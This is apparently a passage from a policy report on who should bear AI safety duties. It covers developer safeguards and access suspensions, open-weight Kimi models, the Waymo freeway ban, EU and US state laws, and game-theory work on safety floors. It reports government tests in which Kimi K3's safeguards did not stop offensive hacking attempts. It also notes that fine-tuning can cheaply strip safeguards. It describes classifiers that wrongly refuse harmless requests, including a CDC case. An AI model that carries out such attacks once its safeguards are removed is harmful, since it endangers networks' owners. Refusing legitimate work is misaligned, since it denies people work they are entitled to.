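The top and bottom rows differ greatly in practice. Red Hot Cyber reported that on June 12, 2026 Anthropic suddenly suspended access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for all partners in Project Glasswing, its restricted programme for defensive cybersecurity, apparently through no fault of theirs. It restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations only after the US government approved this and lifted export controls on the model. Nobody could have cut off access to a model that people had already downloaded.

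### When the weights are public

Moonshot, a Beijing company, has published the weights of several powerful models in its Kimi series. It released Kimi K3 under its own licence, which, according to TechInformed, lets others run the model on their own infrastructure, where Moonshot cannot easily check whether they follow the terms.

The model's own safeguards did not help much either. The UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested K3 on offensive hacking, and CAISI reports that the safeguards did not stop it from attempting such tasks. In a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, K3 reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American models reached step 28.5. The Decoder notes that K3 still set a new high for open-weight models.

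A developer could train its next open model to refuse more firmly, but Williams and colleagues point out that users can weaken safeguards by altering a model, and that the danger may be greater when the weights are public.

Moonshot took another approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro, announced in October 2026. It removed cyber-related material from the model's training data and practice environments while keeping general coding skills. This filtering requires nothing of the deployer, so it isn't a safety condition as defined here, and it works whether or not the deployer has read the licence.

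The filtering also worked only in part. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, K3.1 Pro scored 81.0% on Moonshot's test of finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, while a similar version without the risk-reduction measures scored 90.5%. K3.1 Pro still outperformed its predecessor, so somebody who wants to attack a hospital's network has a better free tool than before. Moonshot's stated aim was only to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

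This method also required Moonshot to choose one level of hacking skill for everyone, including the defenders it hopes will use the model to secure old software. Anthropic, by contrast, can give a vetted security team the unrestricted version of a model and everyone else the restricted one. Moonshot chose before release, and it can correct a mistake only in a later model, which nobody has to install.

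Moonshot may have had other reasons for its restraint. A week before the announcement, China had proposed controls on exporting AI technology that generates malicious software. A law of this kind applies to the developer before publication, when the release can still be prevented.

### False alarms

Automatic safeguards will sometimes stop people who are doing nothing wrong. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it said its classifiers would trigger in less than 5% of sessions, but conceded that it had tuned them conservatively and that they would catch some harmless prompts, according to iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use*.

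Some false alarms are unavoidable because serious misuse is rare. Suppose that 100 of a million sessions are by real attackers, and that the safeguards catch all 100 but also trigger by mistake in only 1% of the others. They would interrupt about 10,100 sessions, 99% of them harmless. Making the safeguards less sensitive would spare many of the harmless users, but would probably let some attackers through.

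Anthropic has reduced the problem since June. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5.1 & Mythos 5.1* reports that the biology safeguards on Fable 5.1 triggered 85% fewer false alarms on harmless medical questions than the original ones. Fable 5.2 then blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, with about 60% fewer blocks in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology. The 85% figure is better evidence of improvement because it measures only false alarms. Total blocks would also fall if a classifier missed more attacks, though Anthropic says the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones.

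Wrongly blocking a request does less harm if the request goes to an older model. A biology student whose homework question triggers the classifier gets a slightly worse answer instead of a refusal. But a security consultant with a deadline may find the older model useless, and Anthropic set up the verification programme for customers like this.

### The privacy cost of monitoring

A developer that monitors use must be able to read what customers send, which may include medical records, legal advice or details of unreleased products. Paying users of earlier Claude models could opt out of having Anthropic keep their data, and some regulated industries need this option. Anthropic withdrew it for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, requiring all customers to let it keep their data for 30 days. Anthropic said it needed the data to detect new kinds of attack and reduce false alarms, and would not train models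 on it.

Businesses objected that the rule made it hard to use Anthropic's most capable models with sensitive information (Willing, 2026, *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*). OpenAI had announced in August that it would offer safety monitoring without keeping customers' prompts and outputs.

Anthropic responded on September 1 with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it developed with more than 100 customers. Prompts and responses stay in cloud storage that the customer controls, where Anthropic's automated monitoring runs on them. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) also argues that monitoring is needed because some attackers had used credentials stolen from business customers, and such thefts are hard to detect without seeing the traffic. Larkspur might welcome monitoring if it exposed a thief using its account.

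Customers get the same controls through a cloud partner as they do directly from Anthropic, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. Anthropic doesn't charge for the controls, but customers pay their cloud provider for storage. Companies including Salesforce and Stripe were testing the system in early November. On November 23, Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* that enterprise customers could now keep the data on their own servers.

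Leaving the monitoring records with the customer answers much of the privacy objection for large companies. It may also let a reluctant customer withhold the records that monitoring depends on, though Anthropic could presumably still close the account of a customer whose records disappeared.

PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* notes that the June rule still applies to subscribers who are not enterprise customers. Anthropic imposed the same condition on everyone, but within three months the customers with bargaining power had got it changed for themselves.

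### Acting without appeal

A deployer that a developer blocks or suspends has to ask the developer to reconsider, whereas a company that loses a lawsuit can usually appeal to a higher court. For example, customers who think Claude's cybersecurity safeguards have blocked legitimate work can request an adjustment through Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case* form, and Anthropic decides the result. According to the form, organisations with zero data retention are not currently eligible and should speak to their sales representative, so the customers most careful about privacy have a harder route.

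Important customers get more attention. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. According to the court, once Anthropic learned of this, it worked promptly with its partners and the government to let the agency use the model for its mission. A small customer, such as a two-person security consultancy, is unlikely to get the same help.

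Speed is the main argument for letting developers act alone. If OpenAI had needed a hearing before it suspended FoloToy, the bears might have stayed connected to GPT-4o through the Christmas season. The need for speed justifies acting first, but it is no reason to skip an independent review afterwards. Parents might have learned from such a review what FoloToy had changed before its toys went back on sale, since neither company explained the changes in much detail.

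Customers can't appeal a restriction they don't know about. Fable 5 came with a safeguard that made the model less useful when it detected someone trying to build a competing frontier model. iTnews reports that, unlike the other classifiers, this one did not switch to an older model or notify the user. Anthropic had a reason for secrecy, since a warning would have prompted the people it targeted to look for a way around the safeguard. But a researcher flagged by mistake would only have noticed that Claude was strangely bad at the work, and Anthropic had a commercial interest in who was flagged.

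## What regulators can require of deployers

Unlike a developer's terms, a regulator's conditions still bind a deployer that changes supplier or switches to open weights. But a regulator needs a law that gives it the power to impose those conditions, and it usually has to follow a procedure that a developer can skip when closing an account.

### Four forms of public condition

A *ban* rules out a practice for everyone in advance. The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, forbids employers to use AI to infer workers' emotions from their faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons. If a call centre in Lyon ran software that scored how cheerful its staff sounded, the regulator would have to prove only that the call centre used it, not that it harmed anyone, and the call centre could not defend itself by showing that the scores were accurate. In the United States, Nevada,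 Illinois and Tennessee have restricted the use of AI to provide mental health care, according to Mondaq's *Pennsylvania Sues Character.ai Over Chatbot That Posed As Licensed Psychiatrist*. A ban that is too broad harms deployers with a safe product, and the people it would have helped, until the legislature changes the law.

A *permit* is a regulator's permission to operate, and an applicant cannot start until it shows that its system is safe enough. Delay therefore hurts the applicant and anyone who would have benefited from the service. Few AI deployers need a permit. California requires one for driverless cars, but a company can launch a chatbot there without permission.

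Under a *continuing duty*, a deployer can start without permission but must keep doing something, such as maintaining a crisis protocol or reporting incidents. The authority must prove that the deployer failed to do it, but not that the failure hurt anyone. Record-keeping duties make this easier because they oblige the deployer to create the evidence. The deployer normally keeps operating during an investigation, so the people who use its product, or are subject to its decisions, bear the risk of delay.

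An *order after harm* comes from a court or a regulator once something has apparently gone wrong. On May 1, 2026, Pennsylvania and its medical board sued Character.AI over a user-created character called Emilie. According to Mondaq's account of the complaint, Emilie claimed to have practised as a psychiatrist for seven years and, when asked, gave a false Pennsylvania licence number. The state asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that applies before trial, to stop chatbots on the platform from acting as medical professionals. The state has to persuade a judge that its law on medical practice covers a chatbot. The company answers that its characters are fictional and that every chat carries a disclaimer. A company in this position can carry on until a court grants an order.

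Plaintiffs can already sue deployers under older laws. Mondaq's *AI Chatbot Regulation* describes an analysis of 284 legal disputes over AI that involved deployers. Claims that a website's chatbot illegally recorded visitors rose from 2 in 2021 to 30 in 2025. These claims target the company that put the chatbot on its website, not the vendor that built it.

### California takes Waymo off the freeways

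Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, develops the driving software and deploys it in the taxis it runs, so California has only one company to deal with, and that company cannot blame a software supplier.

Waymo answers to two California agencies. The California Public Utilities Commission reviews how it protects passengers. The commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) records that it approved an updated safety plan in August, when Waymo was expanding its territory and adding a new vehicle. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether the cars may use public roads. Under the DMV's current rules, set out in its *Order to Adopt*, an applicant with ordinary cars must first test them for at least 50,000 miles. It must also describe its *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe. The DMV approves the application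 only if testing satisfies it that the cars pose no unreasonable risk.

In April 2026, the California DMV adopted rules that give it new enforcement tools, including the power to restrict an autonomous vehicle fleet's size, location or speed, or the weather in which it operates (*New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). A regulator that can only shut down a whole business may hesitate to act, and a targeted restriction is easier to justify.

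On November 5, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another Waymo tried to get around highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic on a San Francisco freeway. On November 11, California's DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any freeway in the state. The DMV cited an "imminent hazard to public safety" from repeated entries into zones where people were working, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

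After similar incidents in the spring, Waymo paused freeway rides and recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles. It gradually resumed freeway rides from late July. According to the DMV, the November incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and the corrections that followed it.

A finding of "imminent hazard" also shifts the risk of a slow decision from road workers to Waymo. Normally the DMV must give 30 days' written notice before it restricts a permit. If the company asks for a hearing in time, the DMV must also hold the hearing and reach a decision before the restriction takes effect. After a finding of imminent hazard, the restriction applies at once. The company can still ask for a hearing, which the DMV must hold within 21 days, but the restriction stays in force in the meantime. The DMV's director or a DMV employee conducts the hearing, so the first person to hear an objection works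 for the agency that issued the order. To have the restriction lifted, Waymo must show the DMV that it has fixed the problem.

Waymo said that it was working with the DMV to resume freeway service and that the construction-zone incidents had caused no collisions or injuries. It also went further than the order required by stopping driverless freeway rides everywhere it offered them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where California has no authority (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). It kept testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

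On November 19, Waymo filed two recalls with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator. Each appears to cover the entire fleet of 4,488 vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). One concerns cars that did not stay stopped for police hand signals, a problem Waymo had already corrected with a software update. The other concerns closed freeway lanes. Waymo counted eight incidents between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9. Until it has a final fix, its remedy is to keep the cars off freeways. This nationwide pause began as a voluntary commitment and is now part of a federal recall.

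The recall gives California another ground to act. The DMV's rules let it immediately suspend any vehicle with an open federal recall of its driving software, which now seems to include every Waymo car. Waymo could hardly have avoided the recall, since the problem was already public, but such a rule gives firms some reason to delay reporting problems that nobody else has noticed.

Waymo's general safety record is good. Company figures reported by Sataua (2026) in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* cover more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. Over that distance, Waymo's cars had 82% fewer crashes that caused injuries than comparable human drivers, and 95% fewer that caused serious injuries or worse. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that the software and vehicles keep changing, so past miles may be weak evidence of how safe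 today's cars are. Jacobs, in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, reports that an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found 1.28 police-reportable crashes per million miles for Waymo, against 4.06 for human drivers.

That study covered 2021 to 2024, when Waymo carried no passengers on freeways. It began doing so in November 2025, so most of its record comes from city streets and has little bearing on how its cars treat a closed freeway lane. The DMV had to show only that Waymo's cars created this hazard, not that they were worse than human drivers overall. But if Waymo's freeway driving were safer than a person's in every other respect, some of the passengers it turned away would face a higher risk in an ordinary taxi, and nobody would count their crashes against the DMV. The order's narrow scope limits this added risk, since Waymo still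 provides more than half a million rides a week on other roads.

The federal recall system leaves more of the judgement to the company, which chooses a remedy and can usually keep operating, whereas on California's freeways Waymo has to convince the regulator first. NHTSA is now examining whether a software update that Waymo issued in late 2025 failed to stop its cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the remedy.

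### What the EU requires of deployers

The AI Act relies mainly on continuing duties. It calls the company that develops an AI system, or markets it under its own name, the *provider*. Its main duties for deployers apply to *high-risk* systems. Some systems are high-risk because they are used for purposes such as hiring, education or credit scoring. Others are high-risk because they are part of products that already have safety rules, such as medical devices.

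Suppose Halden, a fictional lender in Rotterdam, buys a system that scores loan applicants. Article 26 of the Act would require Halden to:

- use the system according to the provider's instructions for use;
- give the job of overseeing it to people with the competence, training and authority to do so;
- make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative;
- monitor the system, and if following the instructions may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, suspend its use and tell the provider and the authority;
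- report serious incidents immediately;
- keep the system's automatic logs, where it controls them, for at least six months;
- tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system in decisions about them.

An employer must also tell its workers before it uses a high-risk system on them, and public bodies must register their use.

Article 27 also requires some deployers to assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it. This applies to public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and companies that use AI to assess people's credit or to price life and health insurance. Halden would have to describe how and how often it will use the system, who may be affected, what could go wrong for them, who will oversee the system, and what it will do if harm occurs, including how people can complain. It would have to send the results to the authority but would not have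 to wait for approval.

#### When a developer's instructions become law

The first item in Article 26 lets regulators enforce conditions set by a private company. Suppose the provider's instructions tell lenders not to score self-employed applicants, because the system was trained on data about salaried ones, and to have a loan officer review every refusal. Halden's managers find the reviews slow and drop them. If the instructions were only contract terms, the provider might recover as little in damages as a developer would from Larkspur. Under the AI Act, the authority can fine Halden even if no one has lost money.

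Halden had no part in writing these instructions, and in most cases no regulator approves them, because providers of most systems that are high-risk by use check their own compliance. Providers also have a reason to write strict instructions, which help them blame the deployer when something goes wrong. As a partial safeguard, the Act requires the deployer to stop using the system if the instructions themselves seem dangerous, but it gives Halden no right to ignore an instruction merely because it is burdensome.

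There are limits to what a provider can achieve this way, because instructions for use under the Act explain a system's purpose and proper use. A commercial restriction, such as a ban on training rival models, would probably not become a legal duty just because the provider included it. A usage policy for a general-purpose model does not automatically count as instructions for use either. But Anthropic's rule that a qualified person must review a loan refusal would bind Halden under Article 26 if the company that built the scoring system on Claude copied the rule into its own instructions.

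A deployer also cannot escape regulation by using a product for a purpose its developer did not intend. If Halden turned an ordinary chatbot into a credit-scoring tool, Article 25 would make Halden the provider of a high-risk system, with heavier duties than a deployer has.

#### Dates and fines

None of Halden's duties under Articles 26 and 27 apply yet. They were due on August 2, 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that took effect on July 27, postponed them (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). According to the Spanish law firm Garrigues, they will now apply from December 2, 2027, for systems that are high-risk because of how they are used, and from August 2, 2028, for those built into regulated products. The amendments also banned using AI to create child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent.

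| Rule for deployers | Applies from | Maximum fine for a company |
|---|---|---|
| Original bans, such as reading workers' emotions | February 2, 2025 | €35 million or 7% of worldwide yearly turnover |
| New bans on sexual content | December 2, 2026 | €35 million or 7% |
| Duty to disclose deepfakes | August 2, 2026 | €15 million or 3% |
| Article 26, systems that are high-risk by use | December 2, 2027 | €15 million or 3% |
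| Article 26, systems in regulated products | August 2, 2028 | €15 million or 3% |
| Article 27, rights assessment | December 2, 2027 | Depends on national law |

The higher of the two amounts applies, except for small and medium-sized companies, which face the lower one. Halden, with a yearly turnover of €40 million, would face a fine of at most €1.2 million for ignoring the instructions. Each member state decides whether authorities can fine public bodies. The last row of the table reflects a gap in the Act's list of fines, which includes Article 26 but omits Article 27. A lender that skips the assessment therefore faces whatever penalty its country has set.

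AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, points out that the delay does not cover the duty to disclose deepfakes. For high-risk systems, the delay hurts the people the rules would protect. An applicant whom Halden refuses in the spring of 2027 cannot rely on Article 26, although other laws, such as the EU's data protection rules, still apply. The Act as adopted also exempts most high-risk systems already on the market when its rules start to apply, unless their design changes significantly, which gives a reluctant deployer a reason to buy systems early and update them little.

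### State laws in the United States

Colorado passed the first broad American law on high-risk AI in 2024 and replaced it before it applied. The original Act required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing and health care. It also required deployers to assess their systems' impact every year. The legislature postponed the Act from February to June 30, 2026. In April, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to stop the Act, and on May 14 Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189.

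According to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, the new law drops the duty of care and the yearly assessments but keeps duties of transparency, disclosure and record-keeping. If a landlord's software materially influences a decision to reject a tenant, the landlord has to disclose this. According to EPIC, a privacy group, the tenant can in some cases correct wrong personal data and have a person reconsider the decision, but the law exempts many of the industries most likely to make such decisions. The tenant cannot sue, as only the state's Attorney General can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

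SB 26-189, which replaces the Colorado AI Act, is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, though Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned in May that xAI's lawsuit could still delay it. The new law also changes what the state has to prove. Under the old Act, Colorado could have argued that a lender took too little care to prevent discrimination. Under the new one, it mostly has to show that the lender left out a notice or a record, which is easier to prove but does less to change how the lender decides.

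Laws on chatbots have moved in the other direction. Since 2025, legislators in 49 states and the District of Columbia have introduced 464 bills on chatbot safeguards and AI in health care (Tulfo and Liu, 2026, *States Step in Where Congress Stalls on AI Safeguards for Kids*). California's SB 243, in force since January 1, 2026, lets users sue for $1,000 per violation. Under its successor, SB 1119, the default settings must prevent a child's chatbot from remembering earlier conversations or sending push notifications, and must limit the child to an hour at a time and two hours a day. Larkspur would have to redesign its product to meet these limits, whereas it can meet many of SB 243's duties with notices and a written protocol.

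### Limits on the power

A deployer that objects to a public condition can challenge the authority's power to set it. Four limits matter most.

#### Federal law

Congress can override state laws through preemption, the same doctrine that may weaken some licence terms. EPIC calls Colorado's Act a prime target of the Trump administration, and in December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order does not repeal state laws, so deployers have to comply with them until Congress overrides them or a court blocks them.

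A federal law could set a ceiling, which would override stricter state rules, or a floor, which would leave them in place. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, is reworking the FRONTIER Act so that it would override only less strict state laws. Her Republican co-author has not agreed to the changes. Democrats will take control of Congress in January, but their 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats are well short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto.

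#### Free speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to restrict or compel speech. The American free-speech group FIRE argues in *California's new chatbot law has a free speech problem* that SB 1119 unconstitutionally restricts speech. FIRE says a chatbot's output is protected expression because its developers make expressive choices when they select training data and write instructions for the model. Children have free-speech rights too, and in 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling them violent video games. FIRE also objects that the statute's ban on "excessive praise or flattery" is so unclear that companies will suppress more than they have to.

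The weakest step is the claim that the output is speech. In May 2025 the federal judge in Megan Garcia's case against Character.AI declined to accept that claim at that stage, and the case settled before an appeals court could rule on it. FIRE concedes that if the output were not speech, the government would have considerable latitude to regulate it. The vagueness objection is stronger, because a start-up cannot know how much praise is too much. But a court could strike down the flattery rule and keep the crisis referral, which requires no such judgement. Age checks are easier to defend than the flattery rule but harder to defend than the crisis referral. The Supreme Court upheld them for pornographic websites in 2025, but most conversations with companion chatbots are not pornographic.

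Disclosure duties can also fail in court. In November 2026 the trade group NetChoice asked a federal judge to strike down New York's mental health warnings on social media, arguing that they force companies "to speak the state's preferred message". A court had already blocked a similar Colorado law (Berg, 2026, *NetChoice Sues To Halt NY's Social Media Warning Law*). Courts more readily accept plain factual notices, such as one telling users that they are talking to an AI. New York's new law on chatbots and children goes well beyond notices, and business groups called it unconstitutionally vague as soon as the governor signed it (Atkins, 2026, *NY Bars AI Chatbots From Using Emotional Tactics With Kids*).

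#### Deployers abroad

Regulators often claim authority over deployers abroad. The AI Act covers a deployer outside the EU if people use its system's output inside the EU. If a recruitment agency in Singapore used AI to rank candidates for an employer in Dublin, the agency would have the duties of a deployer, but fining it would be harder. A foreign provider of a high-risk system must appoint a representative in the EU, but a foreign deployer need not. The Irish authority would probably have more success with the employer, which has an office and a bank account in Dublin.

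American states also face a constitutional objection. In its suit against Colorado, xAI argued that the state was regulating activity entirely outside its borders, because the company has no offices there (complaint summarised in Cahill (2026), *xAI Sues To Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date*). This argument became harder to make in 2023, when the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, even though farmers raised nearly all of them in other states. A state that regulates decisions about its own residents is in a similar position to California.

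#### Military and national security uses

The AI Act does not apply to AI systems marketed or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion depends on the purpose, so it covers private contractors as well as armies. An army that used an AI system to select targets would have none of the duties in Article 26, but the Act would apply to police who used the same system to find suspects. National law and the laws of war still bind the army, but they rarely require anything as specific as keeping six months of logs.

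US states cannot fill the equivalent gap, because they may not regulate the federal government's own operations. Colorado's disclosure rules and California's permits could not impose a safety condition on how the Department of War uses a model. Only federal authorities could do that, including Congress, which might attach conditions to the military's budget. Otherwise, the department's use of a commercial model is subject only to the conditions it sets for itself and those it accepts from the developer.

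## Whether to bind the deployer, the developer or both

Many of the laws described above put their duties on the deployer, which seems natural because the deployer chooses how to use the system and deals with the people it affects. But most deployers start from a model that another company trained, and a duty on one company can change how much the other does for safety. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) studied this problem with game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what others will decide, and found that a weak rule on the deployer alone can make a product less safe than having no rule.

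### A game between two companies

In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer gives the example of a company that builds software on a general-purpose model to summarise doctors' notes. The model's developer can make the product safer by training and testing the model. The software company, which is the deployer, can make it safer by checking the summaries against clinical practice, having people review them and monitoring errors.

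In the simplest version of the game, safety is a single number that starts at zero, and the moves come in this order:

1. A regulator announces a minimum level of safety, or *floor*, for the developer, the deployer or both.
2. The developer raises the model's safety to a level β₀, which must be at or above its own floor.
3. The deployer raises it further, to β₁, which must be at or above the deployer's floor.
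4. The product earns revenue, and the companies divide it in proportions they settled before either invested.

Either company can walk away, in which case both earn nothing. Otherwise their profits are:

- Developer's profit = δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²
- Deployer's profit = (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

Here r is the revenue from each unit of final safety, and δ is the developer's share of it, between 0 and 1. The numbers c₀ and c₁ set how expensive safety is for the developer and the deployer. Costs are quadratic, so an improvement twice as large costs four times as much. The deployer pays only for the safety it adds to the developer's work.

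Suppose that r, c₀ and c₁ all equal 1 and the companies split revenue equally. With no rule, each extra unit of safety earns the deployer half a unit of revenue. Adding an amount x costs x², so each further unit costs about 2x. The deployer therefore stops when 2x reaches 0.5, at x = 0.25, however much safety the developer has added. The developer makes the same calculation and also adds 0.25, so the final product has a safety of 0.5. Each company receives 0.25 in revenue, spends 0.0625 and keeps 0.1875.

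### How a weak floor backfires

Suppose the regulator requires the deployer to reach a safety level of 0.49, slightly below the product's existing 0.5. The developer can then invest nothing and rely on the deployer to do all the work. The developer receives half of 0.49, which is 0.245, at no cost. The deployer receives the same revenue but spends 0.49², or 0.2401, and keeps 0.0049. It carries on because walking away would earn it nothing, and safety falls from 0.5 to 0.49.

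Without the rule, a developer that invested nothing would end up with a product at 0.25 and a profit of 0.125, so it has a good reason to invest. The floor removes that reason by guaranteeing that the deployer will make up the shortfall.

In this example the floor mainly hurts the deployer's profit, since safety falls by only 2%. A lower floor can reduce safety more. At 0.38, the developer still prefers to invest nothing, because it then earns half of 0.38, or 0.19, which is slightly more than the 0.1875 it would earn otherwise. The final product is 24% less safe than with no rule. Below 0.375, the developer returns to its original plan and the floor has no effect. So only floors between 0.375 and 0.5 backfire here.

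### Why two floors can help both companies

Suppose instead that the regulator sets a safety floor of 0.5 for the developer and 1 for the deployer. Each company adds 0.5 of safety and spends 0.25. The product's safety reaches 1, and each company keeps 0.25, more than it earned with no rule.

| Rule | Developer raises safety to | Final safety | Developer's profit | Deployer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
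| None | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Deployer must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.0049 |
| Deployer must reach 1 | 0.29 | 1 | 0.41 | 0 |
| Developer must reach 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.3125 |
| Developer must reach 0.5, deployer 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The companies need a law to make them richer because each pays the full cost of its own work but receives only half of the revenue from it, and so does too little. They could promise each other to do more, but the deployer moves last. Once the developer has paid to reach 0.5, the deployer keeps 0.3125 if it stops at 0.75 and only 0.25 if it goes on to 1 as promised. The developer expects the deployer to stop at 0.75, which would leave the developer with 0.125, so it does not make the extra investment either.

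The deployer's floor makes the promise believable, because breaking it is no longer allowed. Economists call this a *commitment device*. Laufer and colleagues suggest this may help explain why some AI companies ask for regulation.

A contract between the developer and the deployer could in principle achieve the same result if it set minimum levels of safety as well as dividing the revenue. But the developer would need to be able to enforce the deployer's promise, and, as shown earlier, it can recover little under standard terms when a customer breaks one.

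The third row of the table complicates the case for binding both companies, because a strict floor on the deployer alone also brings safety to 1. The developer has to do some of the safety work to keep the deployer from walking away, but it does only as much as it must and takes all the profit. A real deployer left with no profit would probably leave the market. Adding a floor on the developer mainly decides who pays for safety when the deployer's floor is strict, but it can prevent a loss of safety when the deployer's floor is weak.

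### What the theorems prove

Laufer and colleagues prove that in every game of this simple form, some floor on the deployer backfires if both companies get some of the revenue. They also prove that the regulator can always make both companies better off by setting both floors slightly above the levels the companies would choose for themselves.

But a weak rule on both companies can still backfire. In the example above, floors of 0.1 on the developer and 0.45 on the deployer would lower final safety to 0.45. Rules on the developer alone never backfire in the model.

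In a June 2025 revision, Laufer and colleagues let the companies invest in performance as well as safety. They prove that some weak floor on the deployer still backfires if each company would invest in both without a floor. That condition might fail if safety made performance much more expensive, because a company might then choose only one. If nobody would have invested in safety anyway, a floor could not make things worse. The proof that two floors can benefit both companies also excludes cases where safety and performance help each other very strongly, since the market may then already reward companies enough for investing in both.

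The companies can also bargain over the split of revenue after they hear about the rule. In one version of the 0.49 example, they choose the split that gives them the largest total profit. The developer then takes 87.75% of the revenue and raises safety to 0.245, and the deployer raises it the rest of the way, so safety is still 0.49. The developer earns 0.37 and the deployer earns nothing. A deployer seems unlikely to agree to this, but Laufer and colleagues also tried bargaining rules that protect the weaker side in 49,686 simulated games, and weak floors still backfired in some of them.

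### What the model assumes

In the model, a company that misses its floor is always penalized, so neither company considers breaking the rule. Real deployers often consider it, as the next section discusses.

It also assumes that revenue rises with safety. A hospital buying software to summarise notes may well pay more for fewer errors, but teenagers choosing a companion chatbot probably won't pay more for a good crisis protocol. Where customers don't reward safety, companies have little reason to invest in it without a rule, so a weak rule can't reduce that investment much.

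Another assumption is that the deployer can make up for whatever the developer leaves undone. If the deployer could not improve the AI model at all, a developer that invested nothing would have no product to sell under the rule, and the floor would not backfire. Laufer's description of the industry suggests that real deployers can make up for only part of what the developer leaves undone. The company that summarises doctors' notes can add human review, but it can't easily find weaknesses in the underlying AI model. In the economic model, all safety work is also interchangeable, so enough review at the clinic can replace any amount of testing at the developer.

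Finally, the deployer in the model can only improve safety. In practice, further training can damage an AI model's safeguards, which Laufer and colleagues mention as a subject for later work.

Laufer says the model does not measure any existing law or show whether audits, taxes or liability would work best. The model therefore cannot show whether the EU AI Act, which places duties on both providers and deployers, sets them at the right level. But it does give regulators a reason to ask what the developer will do before setting a modest standard for the deployer.

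### A reply with competing deployers

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) presents a model in which weak rules do not backfire. A single developer sells access to several competing deployers, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers wrong legal advice about cancellations. The developer first invests in safety. Each deployer then bargains with it over the access fee and does its own safety work, and finally the deployers compete for customers. Accidents cost the deployers money through lost reputation or fines.

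In this model, a minimum safety standard for deployers or for the developer either raises investment or leaves it unchanged. Competition pushes deployers to invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's total profit. The developer may invest too little, because its fees capture only part of its work's value to customers. Very strict rules can still do harm by making deployers give up the AI model or driving the developer out of the market.

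Tsoy attributes the different result to the quadratic costs in the earlier model and to its treatment of competition and bargaining. Bargaining alone cannot explain the difference, since Laufer and colleagues also found backfiring when the companies bargained over the split. The timing of the bargaining probably matters more. In Tsoy's model the companies settle the fee after the developer has done its safety work, so a careless developer gets a lower fee. In the earlier model they settle the split first, and the developer keeps its share even if it then does no safety work.

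The deployers also behave differently. Tsoy's deployers bring the product up to the level of safety they prefer, however little the developer has done, so a floor below that level requires no extra work from them. In the example from Laufer and colleagues, a deployer left to do everything would stop at 0.25, so a floor of 0.49 becomes a heavy burden once the developer stops investing.

Which paper's model fits better depends on the customer. A large bank that negotiates its price can demand a discount for an AI model that needs a lot of extra safety work. A start-up such as Larkspur, the companion-chatbot company from earlier sections, pays the list price and cannot bargain for a discount if the developer spends less on protecting teenagers. It could switch developers, though, and such competition might discourage developers from leaving all the work to their customers. Neither paper's main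 model includes this competition. Tsoy's results also assume perfect enforcement and leave out catastrophic risks.

### Regulating companies that modify models

Williams and colleagues begin with the danger that a company building on an AI model will make it less safe, which Laufer's model leaves out. They cite research showing that further training can cheaply strip out a model's safeguards, and can weaken them by accident even when the training data is harmless. They consider three ways for governments to respond.

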